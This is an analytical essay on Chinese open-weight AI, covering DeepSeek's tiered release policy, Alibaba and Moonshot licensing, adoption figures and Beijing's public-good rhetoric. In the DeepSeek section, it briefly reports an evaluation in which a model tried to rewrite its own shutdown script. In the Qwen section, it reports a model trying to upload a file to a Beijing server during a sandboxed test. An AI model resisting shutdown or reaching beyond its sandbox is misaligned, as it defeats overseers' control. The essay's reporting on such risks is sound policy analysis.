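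DeepSeek has been much less open about its data. Its papers describe the training data for R1's base model as ordinary web pages and e-books, but the Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquired the data. R1 therefore doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Liang's arguments about talent and ecosystems don't explain the secrecy. DeepSeek hasn't given a reason, but it may be legal caution over copyright or a wish to keep one advantage that competitors could copy cheaply.

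Liang has kept his word on weights for as long as anyone could check, and has given up some income to do so. Having a world-leading model would be a harder test of that commitment, but DeepSeek has not had one. In May 2026, he said the company was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with about a twentieth of the computing power. According to 李 and 温, he said the entire 50 billion yuan would not pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones.

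### The rules of December 2026

Until late 2025 DeepSeek said little about the dangers of its models. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the company evaluated severe risks internally that year but published no results. Its first published safety evaluation, in *Nature*, found that open models, including R1, were particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its guardrails (summarised in Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*). In November 2025 a senior employee, Chen Deli, publicly warned of AI's "dangerous" effects on society (Thorbecke 2025, *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*). Liang seems to have had other priorities. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in his four hours with investors.

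On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page *Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. For each, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model that can deceive people but does not tend to is a different case from one that deceives them unprompted.

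The evaluators then place the model in one of three tiers for each domain by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk domain | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without external guardrails and the ethics committee's approval |
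| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

A red-line analysis estimates how close the remaining risk is to a level DeepSeek would not accept. At L2, the company must also consider a staged release and should prefer safeguards that still work after release, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

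Hosting a model and releasing its weights need separate approvals. The filters on DeepSeek's own service aren't included with the weights, so DeepSeek tests the model again without them before any open release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

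The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It oversees the whole policy and can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. The staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release, but everyone with a vote works for DeepSeek.

### One model through the tiers

Imagine that DeepSeek has finished a new model and scores its ability at cyberattacks at 70 out of 100. The strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed one 80. In the other three domains the new model is weaker than open models that anyone can already download. (DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and has published no such scale, so the scores only show how the comparison works.)

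The model is L1 in three domains and L2 in cyberattacks, so DeepSeek has to apply the stricter procedure before releasing the weights. Meanwhile, it could offer the model on its website with filters against hacking requests if the evaluators found the remaining risk acceptable. Before a release of the weights, the evaluators would remove the filters, test the model again and judge how close it came to the red line. The committee might let a few security companies try the weights before the public got them, or it might refuse.

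If the model had scored 82, it would have been L3, because one domain is enough to put a model at that level even if it is mediocre at everything else. DeepSeek could still host the model, but could release the weights only if the analysis showed a margin of safety. DeepSeek might also train the hacking ability out of the model and evaluate the altered version the same way.

Now suppose DeepSeek holds back the model that scored 82 and looks at it again a year later, when the best closed model scores 95. The withheld model is just as dangerous as before, but it has dropped to L2, or to L1 if another developer has meanwhile released open weights that score 85.

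There is a good argument for the drop to L1, since one more model adds little risk when attackers can already download a stronger one. That argument doesn't justify the drop from L3 to L2, because the stronger model in that comparison is closed, and its developer can still block people who misuse it. L2 models still need a red-line analysis, and DeepSeek's evaluators must record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. But another developer's careless release could loosen the rules for DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's release could then loosen them for anyone who adopted the same policy.

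Because the tiers are relative, how much DeepSeek can release also depends on how fast its American competitors move. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January for safety reasons, and that OpenAI had paused some internal training. If the closed companies slowed down for long, DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner and have to withhold more.

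### What this does to the capture argument

DeepSeek still defends open weights in the policy, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and allow users to keep data on their own machines. It also accepts that released weights carry a risk that a hosted service doesn't, and that this risk could justify withholding some of them. DeepSeek is one of the best-known open developers and has a strong commercial reason to deny both points, so its position makes it harder to argue that such worries are merely a pretext invented by closed-model companies.

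The policy also weakens one complaint about SB 1047, that it made developers responsible for what a model might do without its safeguards. DeepSeek has now chosen to run similar tests and still expects to release most of its weights. The objection about cost still applies to developers with less money than DeepSeek, which has raised 50 billion yuan.

Under its own policy, DeepSeek does the testing, interprets the results and faces no penalty if it changes its mind, whereas a law could require outside audits and impose fines. A supporter of the capture argument could consistently welcome the policy and oppose a licence, because a regulator might be too easily influenced by OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies also sometimes adopt voluntary rules to make binding ones look unnecessary. There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek did so, but because it might have, its policy deserves as much suspicion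 as a closed-model company's request for regulation.

The policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed thresholds, which leaves outsiders little to check and makes the policy hard to enforce from outside. DeepSeek had some reason to avoid thresholds, since a number can go out of date quickly. Each new model is supposed to come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek evaluated, a summary of the results and its reasons for the release. The company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, the case where the public would most want to see it. 刘 doubts whether such voluntary commitments will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

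That conflict could arise at an awkward time, because the L3 rule will start to matter just as DeepSeek catches up with the closed companies. A closed model would then be worth far more to DeepSeek, and the policy would give it a respectable reason to keep the weights. This may happen soon, since Liang hopes to narrow the gap with America to six months or even three. It would also test his promise not to keep a stronger model while releasing a weaker one, because the policy allows DeepSeek to do so.

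DeepSeek published its rule in advance, so withholding a model would not in itself prove bad faith, but how it handled the decision would help show its motives. If the danger lay in a single domain, such as cyberattacks, a company that still believed in openness could try to remove that ability and release the rest of the model, or let outsiders examine the analysis behind its refusal. A company that mainly wanted the income would have no reason to do either and could keep selling access to the full model.

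## Alibaba's Qwen and the business case for giving models away

DeepSeek gives up income when it releases weights, because outside hosts can sell the same model and hold its price down. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, can earn some of that income back because businesses that adopt a free Qwen model may rent its computers to run it. But Alibaba has not consistently released its strongest models. It kept them closed in the first half of 2026, opened one in August and kept the next one closed in November.

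### Free models and rented computers

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A model is useless without a computer to run it, so a company that rents out computers gains when good models are free, and may gain even if it pays to train them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company earns $5,000 a year from each business that rents its computers to run a model. If it keeps its own model closed, 10,000 businesses use it and each pays another $5,000 a year for the model, so the company earns $100 million. If it releases the weights, 100,000 businesses use the model, but the company can no longer charge for it because other clouds can host it too. To earn the same $100 million, it needs a fifth of those businesses to choose its cloud. It earns $125 million if a quarter do, but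 only $50 million if a tenth do.

If the model is weaker, perhaps only 2,000 businesses would pay for it, bringing in $20 million, while 40,000 would use it for free. The company would then earn as much by giving the model away if just a tenth of the free users bought its cloud services. Openness is therefore most attractive to a company whose model would sell badly. A start-up without a cloud business earns nothing this way, however many people use its model.

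Free models also hurt competitors that depend on model fees. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* notes that good open alternatives make it hard for closed developers to keep their prices high. It lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at about $6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces). Alibaba can accept low model prices as long as it makes money on computing. A rule against open releases would protect its competitors' prices, so Alibaba has a reason to favor the capture argument whether or not its executives believe it.

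### What a company that is behind gains

A closed model from an unknown developer is easy to ignore. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that the model did so poorly that the company opened the weights of later models. American programmers gradually discovered that the open Kimi models were cheap and good at coding. By July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times.

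Openness also helps with customers who distrust Chinese companies. A bank that would never send its records to a server in Beijing can run the model on its own machines, although it still has to trust the model itself. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Users who host a model themselves can at least block such a connection, and outsiders can look for the behaviour.

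Open releases may also help start-ups attract staff and investors. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups this benefit. Liang gave the same reason for DeepSeek's openness before the company was famous.

The scarcity of chips may matter most. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which a developer needs both to serve customers and to train its next model. If it releases the weights, other companies can serve the customers it can't. Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released Kimi K2.5, and its capacity soon ran short. According to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars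 for priority. When K3 arrived in July, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users for a time. Moonshot loses little when another company hosts its model for customers it would have turned away.

Most of these advantages shrink as a company catches up. A famous developer with plenty of chips has less need for publicity or for other companies to host its model, and the model is worth more as a closed product.

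### Alibaba closes, opens and closes again

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has made the argument about complements himself. According to the newsletter AI Central, he said that developers who run open Qwen models locally also need cloud computing once they put a product into service. Alibaba markets Qwen to businesses as an "AI operating system". Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), says this decision might bring Alibaba's cloud more business from across Southeast Asia.

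In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3, including its largest version at the time, under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. But that January it had started a "Max" line, which customers could reach only through Alibaba's app or its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a hosted model. In the first half of 2026 it kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model behind the API as well. AI Central reports that Alibaba promised to keep releasing models in "developer-friendly sizes" but would reserve the most capable versions for paying customers. Qwen3.7-Max was also closed.

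Webster thinks business strategy is the most likely explanation. Alibaba has far more computers than a start-up like Moonshot, so it can serve its own users, and it wants them on its cloud to sell them other services. The cloud business therefore gives Alibaba a reason to close models as well as to open them. An open model reaches more developers, but some will run it on a competitor's cloud, whereas everyone who wants the closed model has to come to Alibaba.

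Meanwhile, Moonshot and Z.ai were trading the lead in open weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Days after Kimi K3 appeared in July, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and it released the weights in August. Webster describes this as a return to open Max weights, but Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models, says in the model's documentation that it had never opened a Max-class model before. Yicai Global thought Alibaba was giving up potential profits for influence, after other Chinese companies had won customers with cheap open models. The timing supports that explanation, because Alibaba opened its best model after losing its lead among open developers by keeping models closed.

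Even then, Alibaba kept some features for the paid version. The downloadable model handles only text and always reasons at length before answering. The paid version also accepts images, can answer without that reasoning and has built-in tools. Liang had promised DeepSeek's investors that his company would not release a weaker model while keeping a stronger one to itself, which is close to what Alibaba did.

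On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights. It said smaller versions would follow soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Qwen4-Max is not clearly in the lead, although withholding its weights is what a company would do if it closed its models once it led. Stan cites Alibaba's own charts, in which the model slightly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, by 75.7 to 74.2, but scored 48.5 on another against 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1.

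Alibaba didn't use the closure to raise its prices, either. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max. That pricing fits a plan to fill Alibaba's own cloud better than a plan to earn a high margin on the model. Alibaba also needs outside hosts less than before. In Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu said that Chinese computing power, including Alibaba's own chips, was "developing faster than we expected".

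Safety could be another reason Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, but the protections it described do little to explain the decision. Alibaba said it had removed training data that would teach the model to attack computer systems and had added training against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. These protections are part of the model itself and would mostly survive a release, at least until someone fine-tuned them away.

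After the change, Alibaba's interest in a safety law depends on which models the law covers. A rule that restricted the release of only the strongest weights would burden DeepSeek and Moonshot more than Alibaba, and might help Qwen4-Max. A rule that also covered small models would cut off the free models that bring developers to Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba would therefore benefit from the regulatory capture argument if a law covered small models, but would not need it otherwise.

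Alibaba's accounts show strong demand for AI but can't show how much of it comes from free models. In the quarter ending 30 September 2026, its AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, about $2.7 billion, according to 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*. That revenue had at least doubled year on year for thirteen quarters in a row. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that cloud sales to outside customers rose 64%, which Alibaba attributed largely to the adoption of AI products. But the thirteen quarters go back to 2023, and growth continued both when Alibaba's best model was open and when it was closed. Some customers were presumably paying for closed Qwen models or running other companies' models on Alibaba's machines.

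### Licences that charge the hosts

Moonshot has found a way to earn money from its models when they run on computers it doesn't own. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the permissive MIT licence with one addition, a duty to display the model's name in very large commercial products (Willison, 2026). The K3 licence of July 2026 keeps a similar duty and adds a condition for companies that sell access to models.

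Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* calls this business "Model as a Service" and defines it as giving outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If a company in this business and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. All their revenue counts, so a host with sales of $30 million needs an agreement even if it expects to earn only $100,000 from K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

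Most other users are exempt. A hospital of any size can run K3 for its own staff without paying. A software company can build the model into a particular feature of its product, but must display the name "Kimi K3" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Anyone can use K3 through a host that already has an agreement.

The licence doesn't set a price. Moonshot negotiates each agreement. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that the company was seeking a share of revenue from the large American clouds after signing similar deals with smaller platforms. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few users can afford the machines to run it, so most will need a host.

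Suppose the most efficient outside host spends $8 to process a batch of work. With a free licence, Moonshot can't charge much more than that for its own service. If the host must pay Moonshot 20% of its revenue, it has to charge $10 to cover its costs. Moonshot then receives $2 for work it did not have the chips to do, and it can raise its own price to nearly $10. Small hosts below the threshold can still undercut both, but only until they grow past it.

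Alibaba copied the idea and widened it in August. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) gives the reported threshold for Qwen3.8-Max as $50 million over 12 months. The condition also applies to companies that sell an "AI work assistant". The Qwen Community License 1.0, a related licence for a smaller model, defines this as a product mainly for coding or office work and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. That licence has no revenue threshold, so even a small start-up needs Alibaba's permission to sell a coding assistant based on that smaller model.

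| Licence | Who needs a separate agreement | Revenue threshold over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models | $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Companies that sell access to models or AI work assistants | $50 million |
| Qwen Community License 1.0 | Companies that sell access to models or AI work assistants | None |

These models are still open-weight, but they are not open source. An open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose, including competing with its developer, and the new licences restrict such competition. This matters little to researchers or to companies that want the model for internal use. It mainly affects inference providers, which now depend on the developer's consent much as they would with a closed model.

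Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) calls Alibaba's licence "platform capture". The term is a bit strong for Qwen3.8-Max, because Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 at about the same time, and customers can switch to other open models. But a company can't easily complain that safety rules would shut out competitors when its own licence lets it decide which competitors may use its model.

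The agreements also weaken one objection to safety rules. Open-weight developers can't monitor everyone who downloads a model, but a developer that can demand payment from every large host could also demand filters and reports of misuse. The published K3 licence requires only that users obey the law. A contract wouldn't bind someone who runs the model privately, but few people can run a model as large as K3. The American government could also forbid hosts from signing such a contract.

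### Baidu's change of mind

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had more to lose from changing its position than Alibaba did, because its chief executive was one of China's loudest defenders of closed models. In June 2025, five months after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu opened the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues call this a U-turn and attribute it to competitive pressure from permissively licensed models.

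Baidu may have changed its mind about openness because DeepSeek had shown that an open model could make a developer famous within days. That would be a reasonable response, but it would rest on evidence that openness was good for business. A company that chooses openness for that reason has adopted a business strategy, and may drop it when it stops working.

Baidu's later conduct suggests that it never adopted openness as a general rule. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce the 4 December 2025 rankings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models' answers. Baidu's best model was tied for first place overall, yet none of the 25 highest-ranked open models came from Baidu. Its best model must therefore have been closed, less than six months after the U-turn. Baidu opened models under pressure from DeepSeek and kept back one that could compete with the leaders, as the commercial explanation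 predicts. But one reversal is not enough to separate the effect of Baidu's market position from everything else that changed in 2025.

### How widely people use the models

Most claims about adoption rest on download counts published by Hugging Face. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of its downloads from August 2024 to August 2025, narrowly ahead of American developers' models at 15.8%. Together, the two countries made up only about a third of the total. In September 2025, Qwen passed Meta's Llama to become the most downloaded family of language models, measured by total downloads since late 2023.

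The lead is larger among derivative models, the altered copies that people make and share. In September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. Publishing a derivative takes some work, so it is better evidence of serious interest than a download. But it doesn't show that anyone uses the derivative, and companies that fine-tune a model on private data rarely publish it.

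Most of the available figures for 2026 are totals, and some come from Alibaba. AI Central puts Qwen's downloads on Hugging Face at more than a billion by January 2026, with 113,000 derivatives. eWeek reports that in August Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivatives for more than 460 Qwen models. The August figures also include ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for sharing models, so they don't show that adoption tripled in seven months.

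Downloads are a poor measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while another's automated tests download the same files every night. Downloads also don't count people who use a model through an API. Small models dominate the totals because they run on ordinary machines. After Alibaba released the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 model, the model's Hugging Face page at one point showed just 978 downloads in the previous month. That count may date from soon after the release, but it also reflects how few people have the hardware to run the model. The model's influence will come mainly through companies that host it for others, each of which needs to download it only once.

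OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models, and its counts of the requests each model receives come closer to measuring what people actually do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has used these counts to compare models in the weeks after their release. The counts leave out everyone who runs a model privately or buys directly from its developer. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most businesses do, which would favour cheap Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no single source gives the full picture.

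None of these figures measures how much money the developers make. In the worked example, the company needed a fifth of its free users to rent its computers. Alibaba knows its own equivalent figure, but outsiders can't work it out from download counts.

### State support and doubtful profits

The Chinese government might have made openness attractive in ways that have little to do with the market. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that its support "played a substantial role" but was not the only cause. The government has encouraged open-source development in national plans since 2017, and in a recent one it urged universities to count open-source contributions when assessing researchers. It also paid for much of the education and public research that produced today's AI engineers. Most of its support has been general like this, though some local governments now fund open-source projects specifically.

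DeepSeek appears to have had little or no direct support before it became well known. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after the V3 model had attracted attention. Official favour then helped bring in business, and one report in March 2025 found that at least 72 local government agencies had adopted DeepSeek's models.

The brief's conclusion looks right, and Alibaba's record since then supports it. Beijing praised open source throughout 2026, while Alibaba closed its strongest models, opened one and closed the next. A constant policy can't explain those changes. Competition and the needs of the cloud business explain them better, although Webster notes that the government has the power to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights and so far has chosen not to use it.

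Meinhardt and colleagues also wrote in December 2025 that developers of open models still depended on drawing free users towards paid products, and that it remained to be seen how lucrative this would be. Revenue has since grown at both Moonshot and Alibaba, but EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose by 60% in the September quarter and pushed its free cash flow further below zero. The new licences suggest that neither company was satisfied with what free hosting brought it. If charging the hosts doesn't bring in enough either, Moonshot will face the choice Alibaba faced with Qwen4-Max, but without a cloud business to fall back on.

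## The Chinese government's presentation of open source as a public good

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have so far decided for themselves which weights to release, but the Chinese government takes much of the diplomatic credit. In official documents, the government has favoured open source in AI since 2017, and since 2025 it has also described AI as an international public good. Foreign commentators often combine these two positions and say that Beijing offers open models to the world as a public good. The main official texts do not quite make this claim, which leaves the government free to change course.

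### Official wording from 2017 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017, five years before ChatGPT. One of its four basic principles was "open-source and open", which DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy* summarises as promoting open-source sharing between industry and academia. Another was to use the socialist system to concentrate resources on major projects. Openness was one of several means to the industrial goal of Chinese leadership in AI technology.

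The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called on other countries to share their knowledge of AI and offer the technology to everyone "under open-source terms". It then opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier, so readers could easily infer that it was the country meant.

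The initiative also calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for testing based on risk. These aims are hard to reconcile with open release, because a developer cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer, and the text doesn't mention this conflict.

In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about the company. According to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025), the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China advocated open-source AI to make services accessible and to share the benefits among countries, though he did not call the model a public good. He also objected to "overstretching" the concept of national security. The ministry was presenting a private company's success as an example of national policy, although that success apparently owed little to direct state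 support.

Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in July, opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind", in an unofficial English translation. This description covers all AI, including closed models that people have to pay for, so it is hard to read as more than an aspiration.

Open source comes later, in the fifth of 13 points. The plan proposes an international open-source community and shared technical documents, which would make it easier to start using AI and avoid wasteful duplicate investment. It also calls for security guidelines for open-source communities, and it supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive technical resources". It doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive, so a government could later keep its best models at home without contradicting the plan.

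Premier Li Qiang delivered the State Council's *2026 Government Work Report*, which was mainly about domestic policy, to the legislature in March 2026. In a passage quoted in Briefly's *China's rubber stamp advances tech independence plan*, the government promises to "boost the open source AI ecosystem", along with AI agents and very large computing clusters. The report also calls for greater technological self-reliance and proposes raising the core digital industries' share of the economy to 12.5% under the new five-year plan. Officials thus present open source as generosity abroad and as industrial policy at home. A free model can serve both purposes, but the domestic one would give Beijing a reason to stop supporting free models if they began to help foreign competitors more than Chinese companies.

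### What Xi said and what others added

Xi Jinping (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said this in a passage about innovation and economic growth, and did not mention open source anywhere else in the speech.

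Much later, Xi said China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI". His examples were all diplomatic projects: a United Nations resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, two Chinese plans for international cooperation, and China's campaign for a new international organisation. He didn't mention any Chinese model or company in the speech. He used "public goods" in the loose diplomatic sense, which can cover almost any benefit that a country offers the world.

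*Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (Alex He, 2026) found no explicit commitment to open models in Xi's speech, the conference chair's statement or the announcement of the new organisation. The link between open models and public goods comes mostly from commentators. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described China as "staking its claim over open models, framing them as a global public good". Xi did not say this, but it is a reasonable interpretation of the whole campaign, especially since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just as the conference opened.

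China's planning commission came closer to presenting open source as a public good in an action plan it issued with other departments on the same day. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists open-source development among the plan's eight areas. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the specialist Johanna Costigan quotes the plan's line about "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South", or developing countries. Scientific goods could include open models, but the phrase is broad enough to cover data or research too.

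WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) says more about open source than Xi did, and attaches conditions. It calls open source a vital path to inclusive AI, but says countries should encourage it "in a responsible manner", protect intellectual property and "respect the independent choices of enterprises". Alibaba made such a choice four months later when it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. A week after the Shanghai conference, a forum that China hosted for the Asia-Pacific group APEC, which includes the United States, adopted similar wording, encouraging members to support open-source models that have strong safeguards (APEC, 2026).

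### Safety and "overstretched" national security

Xi also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist at the Mercator Institute in Berlin, notes in DigiChina's collection that this was Xi's first known warning specifically about losing control of AI. She adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) takes it to mean, in effect, control by Communist Party bodies. But the chair's statement asks leading AI companies to develop their models prudently and equip them with guardrails, which suggests that officials were also thinking of dangerous models.

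Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observes, in the same collection, that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and gave it more attention as they approached the frontier. Western critics find the same timing suspicious in OpenAI or Anthropic, which they accuse of starting to warn of danger once they had a lead to protect. Stronger models are more dangerous, so the timing alone proves little about the motives of either the Chinese government or the American companies. Lu leaves open whether China's change is opportunistic.

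In the same passage as the warning about control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This resembles the Western argument that companies exaggerate danger to shut out competitors, except that Xi accuses unnamed governments of doing so to shut out other countries. But Xi was objecting to restrictions in the name of national security, and he had supported safety laws one sentence earlier. He did not suggest in the speech that such laws would favour closed models. The state media that quoted the Western argument in 2026 therefore went beyond Xi's position.

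His complaint could still be correct. A government can restrict foreign technology for sound security reasons, to protect its own companies, or for both reasons. But China proposed its own export controls on AI three months later, and the complaint would be more convincing if the Chinese government applied the same standard to its own restrictions.

### Applying the economic definition

Economists define a public good more strictly than diplomats do. One person's use must not reduce what is available to others, and it must be hard to exclude people who don't pay. Street lighting is a common example. A loaf of bread fails both tests, because eating it leaves less for others and the baker can refuse to give it to someone who doesn't pay.

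Any model's weights, whether Claude's or Qwen's, can be shared without loss, because a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. But a public good must also be open to everyone, and the developers of closed models can refuse access. Subscription television is similar, since one more household can watch without affecting the rest, but only if the broadcaster allows it. Releasing a model's weights removes the developer's power to exclude people.

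Open weights protect users abroad from losing access to a model they have installed. If a hospital in Nairobi installed R1 in 2025 and Kenya and China later quarrelled, neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could switch the model off. Customers of closed models have no such protection. In 2026 the US government abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. It later reversed the order, but Zweifel-Keegan reports that the episode unnerved executives trying to sell American AI abroad.

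Model weights that are already public come close to the economic definition of a public good, but most of the other things a country needs to use AI do not.

| What a country might want | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the provider withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights with a permissive licence | No | No |
| Kimi K3's released weights | No | By licence, from large companies that sell access |
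| Next year's model | No | Yes |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Training and technical support | Yes | Yes |

Computing power is the most expensive item. Even at half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 fills 1,400 gigabytes. A ministry would need at least ten chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each to load the model, and more to serve many people at once. Small open models run on ordinary machines but are less capable. Zweifel-Keegan argues that Beijing cannot afford to supply computing power for the whole world, and that open weights pass this cost on to the countries that use them. Moonshot's shortage of chips fits that explanation.

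A released model also loses value as better ones appear. The hospital in Nairobi can keep R1 forever, but its doctors will want something newer. Nobody has promised them the next model, and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 explicitly allows the company to withhold its strongest ones.

People can use a public good without paying for it, so private companies usually supply too little of it, and governments fund goods such as street lights through taxes. Companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba bear most of the cost of open models and hope to recover it through cloud services or licence fees. Beijing has paid for education and research that helped these companies, but in its speeches and plans it has not offered to finance future releases or required companies to make them. To make open models a lasting public good in the economic sense, the government would probably need to do one or the other.

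### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on whether openness is safe

A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot control who uses them, so they are available to criminals as well as hospitals. Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about this on a panel in Paris around the start of the AI Action Summit in February 2025. Fu, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, was an academic at Tsinghua University, and Bengio had led the first *International AI Safety Report*. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages.

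Fu argued that open source gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the secrecy of the technology giants made people nervous. Bengio replied that open source also left the technology open to misuse by criminals, but he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

*Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, gives a similar account, including the concession. Fu said openness was beneficial "despite its risks", and presented this as the view of Chinese academics and companies. She and Bengio were closer than the BBC's headline suggests, since she accepted that open models carry risks and he accepted that they are easier to inspect.

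The two sides were mostly talking about different dangers. Suppose a researcher in Brazil discovers that an open model sometimes invents drug doses. With the weights, the researcher can look for the cause, and the developer can publish a corrected version, which hospitals will want to install. Now suppose the flaw is a phrase that makes the model explain how to attack a power station. The developer can correct that too, but an attacker will keep the old copy. The developer of a closed model may take longer to learn of either problem, but can then change the model for every user at once.

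Openness helps most when users want a model's flaws fixed, so Fu's argument is strong for errors and hidden biases but much weaker for deliberate misuse. Bengio's objection matters more as models improve, because a weak model gives a criminal little help beyond what a search engine provides.

Another weakness of Fu's comparison is that weights alone don't show where the training data came from. DeepSeek has not disclosed the sources of R1's data, and those sources might explain some of the model's faults. Fu was right that secrecy makes it harder to check what OpenAI or Anthropic says about its own models, but a closed company can let independent researchers examine a model under supervision without releasing it to everybody.

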